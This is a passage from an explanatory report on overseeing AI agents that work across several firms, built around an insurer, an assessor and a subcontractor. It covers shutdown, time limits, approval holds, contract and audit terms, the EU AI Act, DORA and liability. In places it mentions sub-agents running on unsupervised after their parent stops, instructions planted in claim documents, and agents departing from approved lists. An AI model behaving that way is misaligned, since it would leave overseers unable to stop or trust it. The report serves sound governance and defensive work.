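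The same thing can happen inside one firm. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running unsupervised after the agent that started them has stopped. Their main remedy is recursive shutdown, in which stopping an agent also stops every agent below it. This is fairly simple when one operator controls all of them. When several organisations run the agents, each one has to pass on the order and confirm that its own agents have stopped. An operator may not have a complete list of its agents, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack.

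A time limit can stop an agent even if the cancellation order never arrives. If the subcontractor's agent shuts down after 20 minutes unless the assessor renews its task, a lost cancellation can leave it running for 20 minutes at most. However, a network fault could also end legitimate work by blocking the renewal. Reid and colleagues would also limit the number of sub-agents and the resources they can use, which contains the damage while an operator looks for those still running. Withdrawing the agent's credentials would not stop it from working on files it had already copied.

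Stopping can also leave a job half done. An agent correcting a payment might have cancelled the old transfer but not yet sent the new one. OpenAI's guide warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions, and that its service has no general way to resume a conversation its monitor has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks so that an operator can return to a known good state, though a checkpoint at the assessor can't restore anything at the subcontractor. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the authority to pause work, withdraw access to tools and switch to manual operation.

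### Approval and delay before an irreversible step

An agent may be stopped too late, so checks are most valuable before irreversible steps. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey seem to agree, as 65% wanted agents to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous.

The survey also suggests how to design these approvals. Developers who inspected a list of exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, without close review. The list may help, or careful developers may be more likely to inspect it. Either way, a claims handler can make a better decision from a screen that shows the payment, the agent's estimate and the nine of twelve photographs the agent opened than from an "approve" button alone.

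Where approval isn't practical, a delay between the decision and its effect leaves time to intervene. Reid and colleagues propose such delays for markets, as well as the cooling-off period for purchases. The delay has to be longer than the time needed to detect the problem, reach a person and stop the action. In OpenAI's September case, detection and the start of review took 18 minutes, so a ten-minute hold on a payment would have expired before review began. A one-hour hold would have left 42 minutes to investigate and act.

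These times work only if somebody is on duty. If the alarm goes off on Friday evening and staff return on Monday, a 24-hour hold expires on Saturday, before anyone can act on it. The insurer could count the delay in working hours, but then an honest homeowner with a leaking roof would also wait through the weekend. It could release a small sum for emergency repairs at once and hold the rest. Holding the payment would not protect the photographs of the bedroom, because the agents send those at the start of the job. To protect them, the insurer would have to approve that step in advance.

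## Contracts, audits and legal duties to disclose

The insurer can withhold a payment on its own authority, but it can't make the assessor hand over a log or reveal which model its agent uses. A contract can give the insurer the right to this information. The law requires such contract terms in some industries, and a few laws impose duties directly on the firms that build or use AI systems.

### What a principal can ask for

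Reid and colleagues distinguish the terms that bind organisations from the software they share. They recommend that the terms cover the meaning of important words, standards of conduct, joint tests, incident reports and disputes. The table adds some common outsourcing terms and applies both sets to the insurer's contract with the assessor, using invented time limits.

| Term | What the contract could require | What it would leave open |
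|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | The assessor keeps each claim's logs for three years and supplies them within two working days | Whether the logs are accurate |
| Inspection | The insurer or its auditor may examine the assessor's systems | What happens between inspections |
| Sub-delegation | The assessor uses only approved subcontractors and puts the same terms in their contracts | Whether the agent keeps to the approved list while it runs |
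| Incidents | The assessor tells the insurer within 24 hours of suspecting a problem | Problems that nobody at the assessor notices |
| Model changes | The assessor gives 14 days' notice before it changes the model or its instructions | Changes that the model's developer makes without telling the assessor |
| Joint testing | Both firms' agents work through test claims together before launch and after major changes | Behaviour that appears only in real work |
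| Disputes | A named arbitrator decides from agreed records, and the insurer may cancel an order within 48 hours | Harm that has already reached the homeowner |

If the agent overlooks a hole in June and the ceiling leaks the following March, a log kept for only six months will already have been deleted. The contract could require the assessor to delete routine material early and keep only the evidence an investigator would need, so that photographs of people's bedrooms aren't stored for three years.

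How soon a notice clause requires a report depends on which event starts the time limit. OpenAI's staff investigated a warning on 27 June but connected their agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, so a duty to report confirmed incidents would have begun more than three weeks after the warning. Time limits also add up when notice passes through several firms. If the model's developer, the subcontractor and the assessor each have 24 hours to tell the next firm, the insurer may not hear for 72 hours even if every firm meets its deadline.

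Notice of a model change matters because a new model can behave differently under the same instructions, as shown by the large differences in when models ask for help. Reid and colleagues also note that firms may unknowingly depend on the same model. If the insurer checks the assessor's estimate with the model that produced it, both may overlook the same hole. The firms would learn that they share a model only if there were a duty to disclose it.

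Joint testing can reveal failures that neither firm can find by testing only its own agent. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a claim document, and the insurer's agent could pass it to the assessor's agent. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Riegler and Gautam that found 506 attempts to plant such instructions on Moltbook, a social platform for agents, over 72 hours. If the assessor refuses to take part, the insurer can build a stand-in for the assessor's agent, but the test's accuracy then depends on how well the insurer guesses the real agent's behaviour.

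Firms need separate rules for disputes because, if two firms interpret a word such as "authorised" differently, each firm's log supports its own case. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend agreeing in advance on an authoritative interpretation, the standard of evidence and the arbitrator.

These terms bind the assessor but don't automatically bind the subcontractor. The insurer needs the assessor to include them in its contract with the subcontractor, preferably with a right for the insurer to enforce them directly. A small insurer may be unable to get such terms from a large software supplier that offers every customer the same contract.

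### What suppliers disclose before anyone signs

Customers often have little information to negotiate with. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight items about safety and testing for each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 (56%).

The gap was widest for the 13 enterprise agents, the type a business would buy to automate its work. 66% of their safety entries were empty, compared with 60% for agents that operate a browser and 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight items.

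For 25 of the 30 agents, developers had disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Twelve agents had no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a limit. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 agents, but on some enterprise platforms the customer could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An insurer should therefore ask a supplier how to stop work on one claim without stopping work on the rest.

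The Index is good evidence of what suppliers publish but weaker evidence of what they do. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour, and a supplier may show a customer more under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The Index also leaves out agents built for a single profession, so it would not cover a specialised agent for assessing roofs.

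One of its case studies shows why a supplier's disclosures would not be enough anyway. HubSpot's Breeze platform lets businesses set up agents from templates. HubSpot can't foresee every use of these agents, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. An auditor who examined only one of the two companies would miss how the other affects the agent's behaviour.

### Audit rights that the law requires

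EU law gives financial firms audit rights, so they do not have to negotiate for them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms that buy digital services. Article 30 says their contracts must require the supplier to help when an incident affects its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. The contract must also state whether the supplier may subcontract services that support a critical or important function, and on what conditions.

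For services that support such a function, the contract must let the customer, its appointed auditor and the financial regulator inspect and audit the supplier without restriction, and copy relevant documents. The supplier must report developments that could seriously affect the service, and the parties must plan how the customer can leave. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the parties may agree on another form of assurance. Several customers can share an audit, and a customer may use a supplier's certificates but may not rely on them alone indefinitely.

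These rules would probably cover an insurer that rented its claims agent, and the full audit rights would apply if claims handling counted as a critical or important function. They may not cover the insurer's contract with the outside assessor, because the assessor uses an agent but sells an estimate, which is a professional service rather than a digital one. In that case, the insurer would have stronger rights over software it rented than over an estimate the assessor produced with the same software.

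DORA also can't give an insurer the skill to use an audit right. An auditor who visits once a year may examine a model that the assessor has already replaced. The notice of model changes and the planted test claims discussed earlier would help the insurer decide when to inspect and what to look for.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers more than finance. It distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, from deployers, which use a system under their own authority. Its main logging and oversight duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in employment, education and credit assessment, the areas National Law Review gives as examples.

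The insurer's roof claims would probably fall outside this category, because the Act's entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The duties in the table would apply more clearly to a life insurer that rented an agent to assess applicants' health risks.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Builds the system to record events automatically and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
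| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assigns competent people and monitors the system's operation |
| Serious incidents | Reports them to the market surveillance authority | Informs the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority |

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and tell people when a system helps make decisions about them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. According to VDE, a German technology association, a deployer that cannot reach the provider after a serious incident must notify the authority directly.

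Deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. If the records are on the supplier's servers, the life insurer has no duty to keep them. The provider must also keep the logs it controls, but neither retention rule entitles one company to read the other's records. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires, under a further rule reproduced by the German legal adviser activeMind.legal.

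The two roles also leave out some principals. If the life insurer hired another firm to assess applicants and received only a score, that firm might be the deployer because it used the agent under its own authority. The Act would then require the firm to inform the provider and the authority of a serious incident, but not necessarily the life insurer. The EU's data protection law would partly fill this gap, because a firm that processes personal data on another's behalf must notify the other firm of a data breach without undue delay. This duty would cover stolen health records but not an inaccurate score.

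None of the duties in the table yet applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance harder than expected. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved most high-risk duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* lists the articles on logging and human oversight among the postponed rules. Until the duties apply, a principal that wants these protections has to obtain them by contract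 or rely on other laws.

### Laws that cover only developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models that need exceptionally large amounts of computing power to train. The largest of these developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. As enacted, the Act does not require an independent audit.

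An assessor that rents a model has no duties under this Act, and overlooking a hole in a roof is not a critical safety incident. Even a full audit of the developer would not show which instructions the assessor gave its agent, whether anybody checked the estimates, or where the photographs went. Such laws can help the insurer choose a model, but it would still need to inspect the operator.

### Guidance and private certification

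Official guidance covers operators more directly but doesn't bind them. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority released in 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before using it and to make people accountable for it. It also recommends giving each agent an identity so that an organisation can track it and establish who answers for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* the same year.

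Reid and colleagues recommend both documents for governing single agents, which they treat as a starting point for governing systems with several. It is reasonable to expect no more than that from the documents, because an assessor could manage its own agent well and still have no arrangement with the subcontractor for matching the two organisations' logs.

One possible rule is that whoever runs the "orchestration layer", the software that assigns work to the agents, must keep those logs consistent. This suits a marketplace or a company that coordinates every agent itself. But in the insurer's chain, each firm assigns the next piece of work, so there is no single orchestrator. The insurer could keep the logs consistent for its own claims, but the other firms would have to agree to use its delegation IDs and supply their records.

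Private certification gives a customer some assurance without requiring it to carry out its own inspection. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which links certification to insurance. Reid and colleagues cite it for measures such as restricting agents' permissions and keeping a trusted log. They suggest the idea of the log could extend to an environment shared by several organisations, but the log AIUC-1 describes serves several principals within one organisation. A certificate for the assessor's internal log would therefore not show that an investigator could join that log to the subcontractor's.

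A certificate can also leave out how the agent behaves. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise suppliers mostly presented safety in terms of compliance and data security, and published few evaluations of their agents' behaviour. Common certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover how a supplier protects and manages information. They may give the insurer some confidence that outsiders can't easily steal the photographs, but they don't show whether the agent looks at the photographs.

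Certificates also go out of date. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, asks when certifying a system once is enough and when it needs continuous checks. It also asks who may suspend an approval and what evidence justifies renewing it. The insurer could settle these questions in its contract by treating a change of model, tools or subcontractor as a reason for a new test.

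### When compliance exists only on paper

A firm can meet a documentation requirement and still be unable to oversee an agent. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of companies that present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Useful evidence would name the reviewer and state what they have the power to do, when they must act and how they escalate a problem. It would also record what happened when the system behaved abnormally. According to IAPP, most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies, but they often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

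Jenkins and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. The responsible person or organisation needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalation, complaints and repair. The claims handler can refuse a payment but may have no information about how the assessor's agent reached its estimate. An engineer at the assessor may see every tool call but have no authority over the claim. Together they meet more of the conditions than either does alone, but only if the firms have a procedure for connecting them.

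These conclusions rest on professional and expert judgement. Neither source measured how often paper compliance fails or whether better documents reduce errors. Documents still have some value, because a named reviewer and saved logs give an investigator somewhere to start. But Jenkins and colleagues note that documentation often falls out of date even for ordinary software, and an agent's tools and instructions may change more often.

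An unannounced exercise would be a better test than reading the assessor's policy. The insurer could pick a claim from the previous month and ask for its complete record, the name of the person who could have stopped the work, and proof that this person would have received an alert. If the assessor needed three weeks to find the record, the insurer would know that the contract's two-day limit was unrealistic. The exercise would also show whether the subcontractor could supply its part of the record.

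### Who should answer for the harm

Suppose that the agents overlook a hole and the insurer pays the homeowner $500 too little. There are good reasons to hold the assessor responsible as the operator. It chose the model, wrote the instructions, decided whether a person would check the estimate and could have stopped the work. Having to pay for errors also gives it a reason to prevent them. But the assessor can't inspect everything inside a model that it rents, and a small firm may be unable to pay for many identical mistakes.

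The homeowner, however, bought insurance from the insurer and had no say in its choice of assessor. This supports making the principal responsible. Otherwise, a company could weaken its customers' rights by adding firms to the chain. Under DORA, a financial firm likewise remains fully responsible for meeting its regulatory duties when it outsources a service. The objection is that even a careful insurer may have relied on a log that it had no practical way of knowing was false.

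The developer may be the only party that can correct a flaw in the model. Almost all the agents in the Index used models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so one flaw could affect many operators. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, which can make its manufacturer liable without proof of fault. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so a low insurance payment would probably not be covered. The developer can fairly object that it did not choose the assessor's instructions or remove the assessor's human reviewer.

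Shared responsibility fits the facts best when several firms contributed to a mistake. Jenkins and colleagues argue that existing law assigns duties to roles that don't match how agents' work passes between firms. They want a method that identifies who controlled each decision, what evidence would show this, and when the duty to monitor, intervene or compensate passes to someone else. For the homeowner, though, shared responsibility could mean pursuing three companies for $500 and proving each one's part from records that only those companies hold.

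The law could resolve much of the disagreement by separating who compensates the homeowner from who ultimately bears the cost. The insurer could pay the missing $500 at once, then recover the money from the assessor, which could recover its share from the subcontractor or the developer. The homeowner would need to prove only that the payment was too low. The insurer would have to establish what went wrong, which it is better placed to do because it can negotiate for logs and audits.

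This arrangement depends on what the firms' contracts say about liability. Suppose the assessor limits its liability to its $80 fee. The insurer would bear the other $420 of the loss, and the assessor would have less reason to prevent it. At the earlier cost of $20 a question, asking would save the assessor money only if the chance of error were above 25% (20/80), compared with 4% under full liability. Strong audit rights could let the insurer find out why an estimate was wrong, but under the $80 limit the assessor would still have little reason to improve the next one.
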